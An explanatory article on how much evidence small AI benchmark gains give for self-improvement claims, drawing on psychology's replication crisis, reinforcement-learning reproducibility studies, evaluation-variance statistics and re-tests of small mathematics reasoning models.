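# How Much Evidence Small Benchmark Gains Give for Claims That Models Improve Themselves

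## Self-improvement claims and the lessons of the replication crisis

A self-improvement claim is the claim that an AI system got better at a task through its own activity, by practising on problems, learning from its own answers, or changing its own instructions or code. Since about 2022, many papers have made such claims about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. The usual evidence is that a model scores a few points higher on a fixed set of test questions after the new treatment than before it. The test often has only 30 or 40 questions. Whether such a rise shows anything is a statistical problem, one that psychologists dealt with at length and in public in the 2010s.

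### How a language model is trained further, and how it is scored

A base model has learned to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Further training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate supplied answers. This is called distillation when a stronger model wrote the answers. For example, DeepSeek trained a small mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights on the written reasoning of its far larger model R1. Many self-improvement papers start from the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B.

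Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without example solutions to imitate. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer against the known correct one, and training makes the solutions that passed more probable and the others less probable. DeepScaleR is the small DeepSeek model trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics. In self-training, the model learns from its own answers, selected by a rule such as a majority vote.

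A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a marking rule. Researchers often test small research models on AIME'24, the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that one problem is therefore worth 3.3 points out of 100. Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is. The two can differ widely. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.30 on it and a pass@8 of 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94.

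A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. The evaluation seed determines which answers a finished model samples, so the same model's score varies from one evaluation seed to another. This variation is called evaluation noise. The training seed determines the random choices throughout a training run, so a new training seed produces a different model. Every gain is measured against a baseline, which is often the same model before the new training.

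The simplest kind of self-improvement claim concerns a model that trains on its own correct answers. In STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022), the model writes out its reasoning on problems with known solutions, and the researchers discard the attempts that end in a wrong answer, train on the rest, and repeat. When the model fails a problem, it gets the solution as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL, 2025) uses no known solutions. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards every attempt that matches its most frequent answer. Other systems edit the prompts and software around the model and may not change its weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent, rewrites its own source code and scores each new version on programming tasks. For these systems in particular, it matters whether a paper claims a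 better final system or a better process of improvement. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls these product claims and process claims.

### Psychology's replication crisis

Psychologists were already arguing about the reliability of their findings in the 1960s. Decades later, Daryl Bem reported, across nine experiments, that people can sense future events, and other teams failed to replicate his results. Around the same time, Diederik Stapel, a prominent social psychologist, admitted to fabricating data. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* lists these among the events that started the reforms it reviews. Bem's results were more worrying than Stapel's fraud because researchers saw in them how much freedom the normal way of designing and analysing a study allowed.

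*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used that freedom to produce a statistically significant but impossible result, that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After a statistical adjustment for father's age, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of .040. (The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, and results below .05 are conventionally called statistically significant.) This description is accurate but incomplete. The full version, printed in the same article, adds that there were 34 participants and a third song, that the experimenters checked the results after roughly every ten participants without having set a stopping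 point, and that they had also asked about a dozen other things. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was .33.

The article calls such choices researcher degrees of freedom. Researchers have to decide when to stop collecting data, whom to exclude and what to adjust for, and several answers are usually defensible. To measure the effect on false positives, Simmons and his co-authors simulated 15,000 samples of pure noise for each kind of freedom. A .05 threshold should yield false positives 5% of the time. Choosing between two related outcome measures or their average raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding ten participants per group whenever the first test was not significant raised it to 7.7%, freedom over how to control for gender to 11.7%, and freedom to drop one of three conditions to 12.6%. A researcher who used all four would get a significant result in 61% of experiments with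 no real effect.

Honest researchers can do all of this. In some 30 articles that Simmons and colleagues examined, the cut-off for discarding a reaction time as "too fast" was 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, all of them defensible. They also cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at interim results. *Encourage Playing with Data and Discourage Questionable Reporting Practices* reproduces that survey's list of practices, which was put to over 2,000 psychologists and includes leaving out whole conditions and presenting a surprise finding as a prediction.

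A simulation cannot show how much of the published record was wrong. Measuring that requires repeating the studies, as the Open Science Collaboration (2015) did in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. Its 270 authors carried out 100 replications of work from the 2008 issues of three important journals, usually taking the last experiment in an article. They used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review each plan, and registered the plan publicly before starting. They recruited enough participants that about 89 of the 97 originally positive results should have been significant again if all the effects were real and as large as published, but 35 (36%) were. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from .403 in the original studies to .197 in the replications.

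Other measures gave only slightly higher success rates. The replicating teams judged 39 of the 100 replications successful. For judging a new result, the breakdown is more useful than the overall rate. Of the 32 findings with an original p-value below .001, 20 replicated, compared with 2 of the 11 with a p-value above .04. Surprising findings replicated less often. The experience of the original and replicating teams made little difference.

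*A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* recalls that editorials and a statement by the American Psychological Association disputed the gloomy reading by pointing to hidden moderators. These are unnoticed differences in the participants or setting that make the replication a different experiment. The Collaboration had conceded that they could explain any single failure, but they are a less convincing explanation of the whole pattern. The original effect was larger in 82 of 99 comparisons. Accidental differences between two laboratories should not favour the first so regularly, unless it had adjusted its set-up until the effect appeared, which is another case of flexibility.

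The Collaboration suggested a combination of low power and publication bias as the explanation. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists, and it is low in small studies with noisy measurements. Publication bias is the tendency of journals to prefer positive results and of researchers to submit them. Suppose a treatment truly adds 2 points, and many small studies each measure it with a standard error of 5 points. A measured gain must then reach about 10 points to count as significant. If journals print only significant gains, every published gain is at least about five times the true one, even though the effect is real and no researcher did anything wrong. Low power also increases the share of published findings that are false positives, because it reduces the number of true discoveries while chance keeps producing false ones at the same rate. *The N-Pact Factor*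 estimates that share for individual psychology journals from the power of their studies.

Psychologists came to favour preregistration as a remedy, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. The Beatles experimenters would have had to name father's age, and the number of participants, in advance. They could still have explored their data afterwards, but they would have had to label the result as exploration. Medicine adopted registration earlier. As Vaccaro (2026) recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, clinical trials had long required it, and the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, now holds over half a million entries. In 2011 Simmons and his co-authors had asked only that researchers disclose every condition, measure and exclusion, and they admitted that this does nothing about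 whole studies that go unpublished. By 2018, in *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn put the preregistration of analyses above their other demands. Some journals go further and accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result, which removes their reason to prefer a positive one.

### Earlier episodes in machine learning

Machine learning had its own replication problems before anyone trained a language model to reason. Deep reinforcement learning teaches a neural network by trial and error, for example to make a simulated robot run. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on one such task, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard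 significance test found a difference between them (p = .0016). This was one split on one notably erratic task, so it shows that such a result can happen, not how often it does. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, their own included, had used five seeds or fewer. Some papers had run several trials and reported only the best.

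The baselines were unreliable too. Henderson's group ran three public implementations of one algorithm, TRPO, on the same task with the same settings, and got average returns of roughly 1,940, 830 and 200. An author who chose the third as a baseline could easily beat it. Improvements could also come from something other than the idea a paper proposed. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) cites one study in which the gains credited to a new technique came from implementation details, and another that traced most of the advantage of PPO, a widely used algorithm, over its predecessor TRPO to code-level changes.

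Four years after Henderson, sample sizes had hardly grown. On Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games with two to three hours of play on each, most papers reported three or five runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five published algorithms 100 times each, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported by luck. They found that the median score, which the field was using, required closer to 50 or 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be plenty. One published ranking of two algorithms was probably the wrong way round. Another reported gain, for an algorithm called CURL, came from the scoring. CURL had been scored with a protocol that involves taking a maximum, instead of the usual score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues applied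 CURL's protocol to an older algorithm, DER, its scores rose far above CURL's.

Deep reinforcement learning results still vary widely between runs. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, PPO failed outright in 30% of runs, and the usual reported range, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, did not include those failures. Repeated runs varied much less in their supervised learning comparisons, which used small image classifiers.

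In machine translation research, the problem was less the number of runs than the way papers compared systems. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed how 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 had established that one system translated better than another. Nearly all used BLEU, an automatic score for the overlap between a translation and a human reference, and 74.3% used only BLEU, although researchers proposed at least 108 metrics as improvements on it during the same decade. The share of papers using statistical tests peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their scores with numbers copied from earlier papers, and 38.5% claimed a superior method although the systems had not used the same data.

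Copying BLEU scores from other papers for comparison can mislead because BLEU depends heavily on how the text is prepared. Marie and colleagues took the output of a single Japanese-to-English system and processed the text in several common ways before scoring it. The score rose from 25.5 to as high as 27.8 with the same underlying translation, while most papers treated a difference of about one point as a real advance. In their survey, they counted risky practices and acknowledged that many of the papers' conclusions may have been correct anyway. Discouragingly, these practices became more common over the decade, even though the pitfalls were well known and easy to avoid.

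### Where the comparison with psychology holds, and where it fails

*The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compares the errors made in psychology and machine learning research, and many of them match. Psychologists drift towards analyses that give significant results, much as machine learning researchers drift towards configurations that beat the best published score. Researchers in both fields make comparisons with too few observations and leave out the choices that did not work. The incentives are also similar, since a new method that beats earlier ones gets published and a careful repeat of somebody else's method usually does not.

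The comparison needs some care when it comes to how much researchers can adjust. Vaccaro argues that having to recruit and pay human participants limits how many variations researchers try, whereas another run of an AI model may take seconds and cost cents. Ordinary benchmarking is cheap too, but in her view its fixed test sets and metrics limit what a researcher can adjust. That limit is rather loose for reasoning models. Hochlehnert and colleagues tabulated the settings behind the published AIME'24 scores of 21 open models. Although the questions were the same, the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, ranged from 0 to 0.7, and the number of sampled answers behind a pass@1 figure ranged from 1 to 64.

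The large difference from psychology is that researchers can repeat a test on an identical copy of a model. A psychologist cannot return an undergraduate to the state she was in before the first song, which is why the argument about hidden moderators was so hard to settle. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy it exactly, train one copy but not the other, and give both the same questions a hundred times. If the code and weights are public, settling a dispute over a small gain is largely a matter of computing time. Some obstacles remain, because fixing the seed does not remove every source of randomness (graphics processors can give slightly different results on identical input, as Agarwal's group observed), and companies sometimes change a model that outsiders can use only over the internet without changing its name. Repeating the training also takes far more computing time than repeating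 the test, so researchers skimp on training seeds.

Psychologists have the advantage of recruiting new people when they repeat a study. A second evaluation on AIME'24 uses the same 30 problems. If those problems were in the model's training data, a fault known as contamination, the second score will be inflated too.

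## How much a gain of a few points should change a belief

Suppose a model solves 9 of the 30 AIME'24 problems before a round of training and 10 afterwards, a gain of 3.3 points. How much this should change anyone's mind about the training depends on how much the score could have moved if the training had no effect.

### Where the variation comes from

The score depends partly on the choice of questions. The contest could have used 30 different problems of the same standard, and any given model would have done better on some sets than on others. Evaluation noise adds further variation. If the claim concerns a training method rather than one finished model, the training seed matters too. The hardware and software that run the test also affect the score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and saw one model's AIME'24 score vary by up to 8 points between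 them. They normally averaged ten runs on this benchmark, so ordinary evaluation noise probably explains only part of that spread.

Researchers often respond to noise by running the evaluation many times and averaging. This deals with evaluation noise and nothing else. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (Q + A/K) / n

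Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of answers sampled for each. Q measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question, and A is the average variance of a single mark around that chance. K divides only A, so sampling more answers doesn't reduce the variance that comes from Q. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Q 1/12 and A 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. On a 30-question test, the typical error would fall from 9.1 points with one answer per question toward a limit of 5.3 as K grows.

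Statisticians disagree about whether the remaining error matters. *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because only the generalized figure includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions. NIST lets evaluators choose between the two measures, and they should state which one they are reporting.

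Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, is stricter, and accepts a fixed set of questions as the target only in special cases, such as a driving-theory test with published questions or a famous open problem. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, the number it gets right would vary from one set of 100 questions to the next, with a standard deviation of 5. A lead of 2 is therefore no sign of a better model. A claim that a model has learned to reason better is about problems outside the test, so researchers who make it have to account for this noise.

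### The standard error of one score

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a model that answers each of n independent questions once and gets a proportion p right, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). This includes variation from both the choice of questions and the sampling of answers. At 30% accuracy on 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from 14% to 46%. If two such models take separate tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(8.4² + 8.4²), or 11.8 points. Solving one more problem raises a score by 3.3 points, little more than a quarter of that standard error.

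Miller recommends this interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object to using it on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models of known accuracy and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. At 100 questions, normal intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test's own results, were also too narrow. An interval that Edwin Wilson devised in 1927 and a simple Bayesian one both came close to 95%. The simulation favored the Bayesian method, which assumed the same spread of accuracies, but that method generally did no worse than the normal interval when the simulation used a different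 spread.

The two sides mostly agree. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval works when its assumptions hold, and argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute. For 9 right answers out of 30, Wilson's interval runs from 17% to 48%, which is close to Miller's normal interval. The difference is larger for 29 out of 30, where the normal interval runs from 90% to an impossible 103% and Wilson's from 83% to 99%. For 30 out of 30, the normal interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues are right about small tests, but their correction does not make a small gain convincing. At 30% accuracy on 30 questions, either interval is about ten times as wide as a gain of one right answer.

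Both intervals also assume that the questions are independent, which fails when several of them come from the same source. GSM-Symbolic, for example, consists of school mathematics problems that a program generates by changing the names and numbers in templates. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 of these problems and scored a small model on them. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between questions from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so the 100 problems from 10 templates are worth about 13 independent ones.

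Drawing tasks from shared sources loses less information on other benchmarks. Qiu's typical ρ was about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 code repositories. Forty tasks from two repositories still gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

A comparison is more precise when both models answer the same questions, because a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the training had no effect, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either model. The p-value is the probability that the same number of fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly.

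In the example at the start, the trained model might have solved three problems that the baseline missed, and missed two that the baseline solved. Three to two is the most even split possible for five problems, so the p-value is 1. If the trained model had instead solved every problem that the baseline solved, five newly solved problems would give a p-value of .06, and six would give .03. Six problems are 20 points on AIME'24, so with one answer per problem, no smaller gain can reach the conventional threshold of .05.

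The same gain of 3 points can be good evidence on a larger test. If two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 questions and the new model wins 65 of them, the p-value is below .01. If they disagree on 210 and the new model wins 120, the gain is still 3 points, but the p-value is only just under .05 because more disagreements make a gap of this size more likely by chance. When each model answers every question many times, Miller recommends a different paired comparison, which takes the difference between the two models' average scores on each question and computes the standard error from those differences.

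These quantities also determine how large a test has to be. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain δ at the .05 level, the number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference on a single question. Take δ as 3 points, or 0.03, and accuracy near 30%. If the models answer separate sets of questions, V is the sum of their own variances, about 0.42, and each model needs about 3,700 questions. If they answer the same questions and disagree on 10% of them, V is just under 0.10 and about 860 questions are enough.

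A disagreement rate of 10% is optimistic. Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, for most benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. At 30% accuracy that implies disagreement on about 21% of questions, and a test of about 1,800. Even two copies of one model disagree with each other often when they sample their answers. Miller's own example arrives at 969 questions for a 3-point gain, with no evaluation noise at all, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. (His arithmetic contains a slip: the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes between the two models gives about 730 questions, and 969 corresponds to a correlation of one third. The advice is sound anyway, because most evaluations do have evaluation noise.)

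Pairing and averaging work best together. Wang calculated how large a difference between two typical models near 50% accuracy must be to reach p < .05 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The threshold is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing alone, and between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging over many answers. The same questions are hard for similar models, so little of the error in the measured difference comes from the choice of questions, and averaging can remove the rest. The error from the questions was typically less than half the error from sampling answers when finished models were compared on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. It was about one sixth when two training runs from the same starting model were compared on SWE-bench Verified.

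This matters for self-improvement claims, where the baseline is often the same model before training. If Wang's ratios held on AIME'24, sampling 64 answers per problem from each model would cut the standard error of the difference from about 8.4 points to 3.9 with a ratio of one half, or to 1.7 with one sixth. A 30-question benchmark can therefore still be of some use for comparing closely related models, provided that researchers sample heavily and publish the scores for each question. Wang warns that averaging can favour a method that only makes a model's answers more or less varied.

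### Variation between training runs

All of this is about finished models. To show that a training method works, researchers also need to know how much its result depends on the training seed. Two studies from 2026 reached very different conclusions about this.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek using supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy did not improve, and they spent several weeks building new training sets to fix it. Then they retrained one configuration of a 35-billion-weight model three times, changing only the seed. The scores on a 1,000-question test were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The model always chose its most probable next token, so evaluation seeds did not contribute to this variation. They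 estimated that the variation was roughly twice the test's sampling error, and it was larger than almost every effect they had been interpreting. They withdrew five conclusions.

The low score was partly a formatting failure. In that run the model left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. This suggests that scores occasionally collapse rather than constantly fluctuate, but it is still a problem for anyone comparing two single runs.

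*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) found far less variation when training models to write programs with reinforcement learning. The experiments used three versions of the reward, with three training seeds for each, and the evaluation averaged ten answers per problem. The standard deviation of pass@1 was about half a point or less for models with 32 billion weights, and 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. The rates of particular kinds of mistake varied more than the overall score. In one 32-billion-weight setting, the share of hard problems that ended in an incorrect program had a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

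Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points around their standard deviation of 4.4, and the same calculation for a standard deviation of 0.5 gives roughly 0.3 to 3.1. The two intervals just overlap, although the 0.5 is more secure because it recurred under all three rewards. The studies also differ in training method, model and task, and nobody has worked out which difference matters. The benchmark may also matter. In Wang's comparisons of training seeds, pairs of seeds showed significant differences more often than chance would produce on one set of factual questions, and less often on a commonsense test.

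If the standard deviation between training seeds is 4.4 points, a researcher would need about 34 training runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. If it is half a point, two or three runs of each would be plenty. Researchers can easily estimate evaluation noise from the marks for individual questions in a few runs, because sampling affects each question separately. But a training seed can shift the answers to many questions at once, so they can only measure how much scores vary between seeds by training again.

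### The likelihood ratio for a gain of 3 points

A likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change a belief, which a p-value does not. It is the probability of the measured result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The odds a reader should give the first hypothesis after seeing the result are the odds they gave it before, multiplied by this ratio.

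Suppose researchers measure a gain of 3 points, with a standard error of σ points and normally distributed errors. The likelihood of a true gain μ is proportional to exp(−(3 − μ)²/(2σ²)), which is 1 for μ = 3 and exp(−4.5/σ²) for μ = 0. The measured gain is therefore exp(4.5/σ²) times as likely if the true gain is 3 points as it is if there is no gain. The table shows how this ratio changes the belief of someone who initially gave the training a 20% chance of working. To calculate the number of questions, we assume that the two models answer each question once and disagree on 10% of them.

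| Standard error of the gain | Questions | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | about 30 | 1.13 to 1 | 22% |
| 3 points | about 110 | 1.65 to 1 | 29% |
| 2 points | 250 | 3.1 to 1 | 44% |
| 1 point | 1,000 | 90 to 1 | 96% |

On a test the size of AIME'24, a 3-point gain should move a belief only from 20% to 22%. On 1,000 questions, the same gain should nearly settle whether the finished model is better. Repeating the result on several small benchmarks helps less than one might expect, because five independent tests, each with a 3-point gain and a standard error of 6 points, give a combined ratio of only 1.9 to 1.

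Even these figures overstate the evidence for the claim, because they test a true gain of exactly 3 points, the hypothesis that best fits a measured 3, and nobody predicted exactly 3 in advance. If the prediction is instead that the true gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 points, the ratio falls from 90 to about 22 with a standard error of 1. With a standard error of 6, it falls to 0.97, so a measured gain of 3 points is very slightly better evidence for no gain than for a gain somewhere in that range.

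For a claim about the training method, σ also has to include the variation between training runs, which a larger test does not reduce. Suppose a single trained model is compared with its own starting point on the 1,000-question test. If training seeds add a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the programming study, the ratio for a true gain of 3 points falls from 90 to about 37. If they add 4.4 points, as in the Greek study, it falls to 1.25.

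### When only the significant gains are published

Because of publication bias, readers mostly see the gains that crossed the threshold. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, derived a formula for the share of such positive findings that are true:

share true = power × R / (power × R + α)

R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses that a field tests, and α is the significance threshold, usually .05. Suppose one in five proposed training methods works, so that R is 1/4. If the studies have 80% power, 80% of the positive findings are true. But if the methods that work add 3 points, and researchers measure the gains with a standard error of 6 points, power is about 8% and only 29% of the positive findings are true.

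In *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (2005), a comment on that article, Pauker pointed out that the formula is another form of the rule of odds, in which the likelihood ratio of a significant result is power divided by α. With α at 0.05, that ratio is 16 to 1 at 80% power and 1.6 to 1 at 8% power.

Ioannidis then added bias, which he defined as the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive through selective reporting or flexible analysis. With a bias of 20%, the shares in the example fall from 80% to 47% at high power and from 29% to 22% at low power. Competition has a similar effect. If ten teams test the same idea and readers hear that at least one got a significant gain, the chance that the idea works is only 38% at high power and 26% at low power. Ioannidis listed fields with small studies, small effects, flexible methods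 and many rival teams as the least reliable. He named artificial intelligence as an example of methods still "under experimentation", where researchers report only the best results.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but objected that the formula makes every study look like weak evidence, so the alarming conclusion is partly built in. Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that anyone can put a stricter threshold than .05 into the equations, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between .01 and .05 anyway. Goodman and Greenland's objection does show that the formula suits readers who know only that a result was significant. Readers who have the measured gain and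 its standard error should use the likelihood ratio of that measurement, which can give much stronger or much weaker evidence than significance alone.

Even the true findings among them will be exaggerated, like the 2-point treatment in the earlier example. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposes calculating how much a significant estimate will overstate the true effect on average, and how often it will have the wrong sign. With a true gain of 3 points and a standard error of 6, the significant differences average about 14 points in size, nearly five times the true gain, and about 9% of them have the wrong sign. With a standard error of 1, the average is 3.3 points and the sign is practically never wrong. We should therefore expect a surprisingly large gain on a small benchmark to be smaller when the test is repeated. Choosing the best-scoring of several versions of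 a system inflates its score in a similar way.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the study. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extends Ioannidis's argument to show that replication raises the share of positive findings that are true. Replication often fails, though, and of 166 reported links between gene variants and common diseases that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently. A replication helps more when its power is higher. By Pauker's version of the formula, if one method in five works and two independent studies with 80% power both find a significant gain, the probability that the method works is about 98%, but if both studies have 8% power, it is 39%.

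## Re-running small mathematics models on competition problems

In April 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues released the first version of a study in which they re-ran published reasoning models to check whether the reported gains would hold. Most of these models have 1.5 or 7 billion weights, and anyone can download them. Because the team tested finished models and did not repeat any training, their results are good evidence on whether a given model beats its baseline, but much weaker evidence on whether its training method would work again.

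### How much one model's score moves

The re-runs began with nine models. Six have 1.5 billion weights: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B ("R1-Distill") and five models that other teams had trained further from it with reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR, II-Thought and three versions of Open-RS). The other three have 7 billion weights. Each model was tested with 20 different evaluation seeds on AIME'24, MATH500 and the 40 problems of AMC'23, an easier American contest than AIME.

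The paper's main text reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The 15 looks more like the gap between a model's best and worst runs, because the appendix lists variances for three small models on AIME'24 that correspond to standard deviations of 5.2 to 6.3 points. Even so, the spread is large enough that R1-Distill can easily solve seven AIME'24 problems in one run and ten in the next. Its standard deviation was 4.7 points on AMC'23 and only 1.1 on MATH500, which has many more questions.

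Averaging over more runs reduces the variation in scores, as expected. For R1-Distill on AIME'24, the standard deviation of the average fell from 6.3 points with one run to 2.8 with five, 1.9 with ten and 1.0 with 30. In April, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommended at least ten evaluation seeds on small benchmarks. The version they published in October raises the minimum to 30, although its main results still use ten.

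Scores also depended on the sampling settings. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 moved them by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which limits the model to the most probable next tokens up to a chosen total probability, moved them by up to 8. Chance could explain much of the top-p result. Eleven averages of ten runs each, with an error of about 2 points per average, would typically span about 6 points even if top-p made no difference, and the figure of 8 comes from the most variable of nine models. The temperature effect is too large to explain this way. Settings that made scores more repeatable also tended to lower them, so a team that wants a high score has some reason to choose a noisy setting.

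The 8-point spread between computing clusters also calls for caution, because five ten-run averages would span 4 or 5 points by chance. The software that runs the test may matter too. R1-Distill scored 26.6 on AIME'24 with both lighteval and evalchemy, two common evaluation packages, but S1.1, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 22.2 with lighteval and 17.7 with evalchemy. Each figure is an average of three runs, which makes S1.1's 4.5-point gap about 1.7 standard errors.

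The maximum length of an answer can also make a capable model look weak. Reasoning models write thousands of words before giving a result, and if the limit cuts them off, the answer counts as wrong. When Hochlehnert and colleagues lowered the limit, scores dropped, especially on hard problems that need long solutions. The published AIME'24 scores they collected used limits ranging from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Under a tight limit, training that only shortens a model's reasoning would look like an improvement in mathematics.

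The prompt also affects scores. The team tested each question alone, inside the model's chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), and inside the template with added instructions for solving mathematics problems. Models that had learned to follow instructions did best with the template and added instructions, and worse with the question alone. Some base models may do better without the template because they never learned it. Using the same prompt for both kinds of model can therefore put one at a disadvantage. In reinforcement learning papers, these are often the trained model and its baseline.

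### The re-test

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested many more models with one procedure, using the same software and the same type of rented machine. They tuned temperature and top-p for each model, used the template that suited it, and allowed 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 for models that could not handle more. They added AIME'25 and two larger sets of hard problems, Minerva and OlympiadBench, to AIME'24, AMC'23 and MATH500. They averaged ten runs on the AIME and AMC tests and three on the others.

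These are some of the results from the published version for R1-Distill and models that started from it. The number after each ± is the standard deviation between runs. Bold marks a difference from R1-Distill with p < .01.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (baseline) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 52.4 ± 0.4 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 | 53.2 ± 1.9 |
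| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 | 51.8 ± 0.8 |
| FastCuRL | **36.3 ± 4.6** | 26.5 ± 3.7 | **87.5 ± 1.0** | **56.7 ± 0.8** |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | **30.3 ± 4.3** | **87.8 ± 1.0** | **55.5 ± 1.1** |
| Nemotron-RR | **48.3 ± 6.3** | **33.0 ± 5.1** | **91.0 ± 0.5** | **62.8 ± 0.9** |

Several models scored lower on AIME'24 when re-run than their developers had reported. Scores fell from the published 46.7 to 29.7 for Open-RS3, from 43.1 to 36.3 for FastCuRL, from 43.1 to 37.0 for DeepScaleR and from 34.2 to 32.0 for II-Thought. Random variation alone would have pushed some scores up and others down.

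The most striking result is for Open-RS, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. Almost none of these gains remained on re-testing. Evaluation noise alone is unlikely to explain this. The published score of 46.7 is nearly four standard deviations above Open-RS3's re-tested average, which would be very unusual even for a single run, and it was supposed to be based on 32 answers per problem, which should have reduced the noise. Different settings or a lucky choice among versions saved during training could have contributed, but re-testing the final model cannot distinguish between these explanations.
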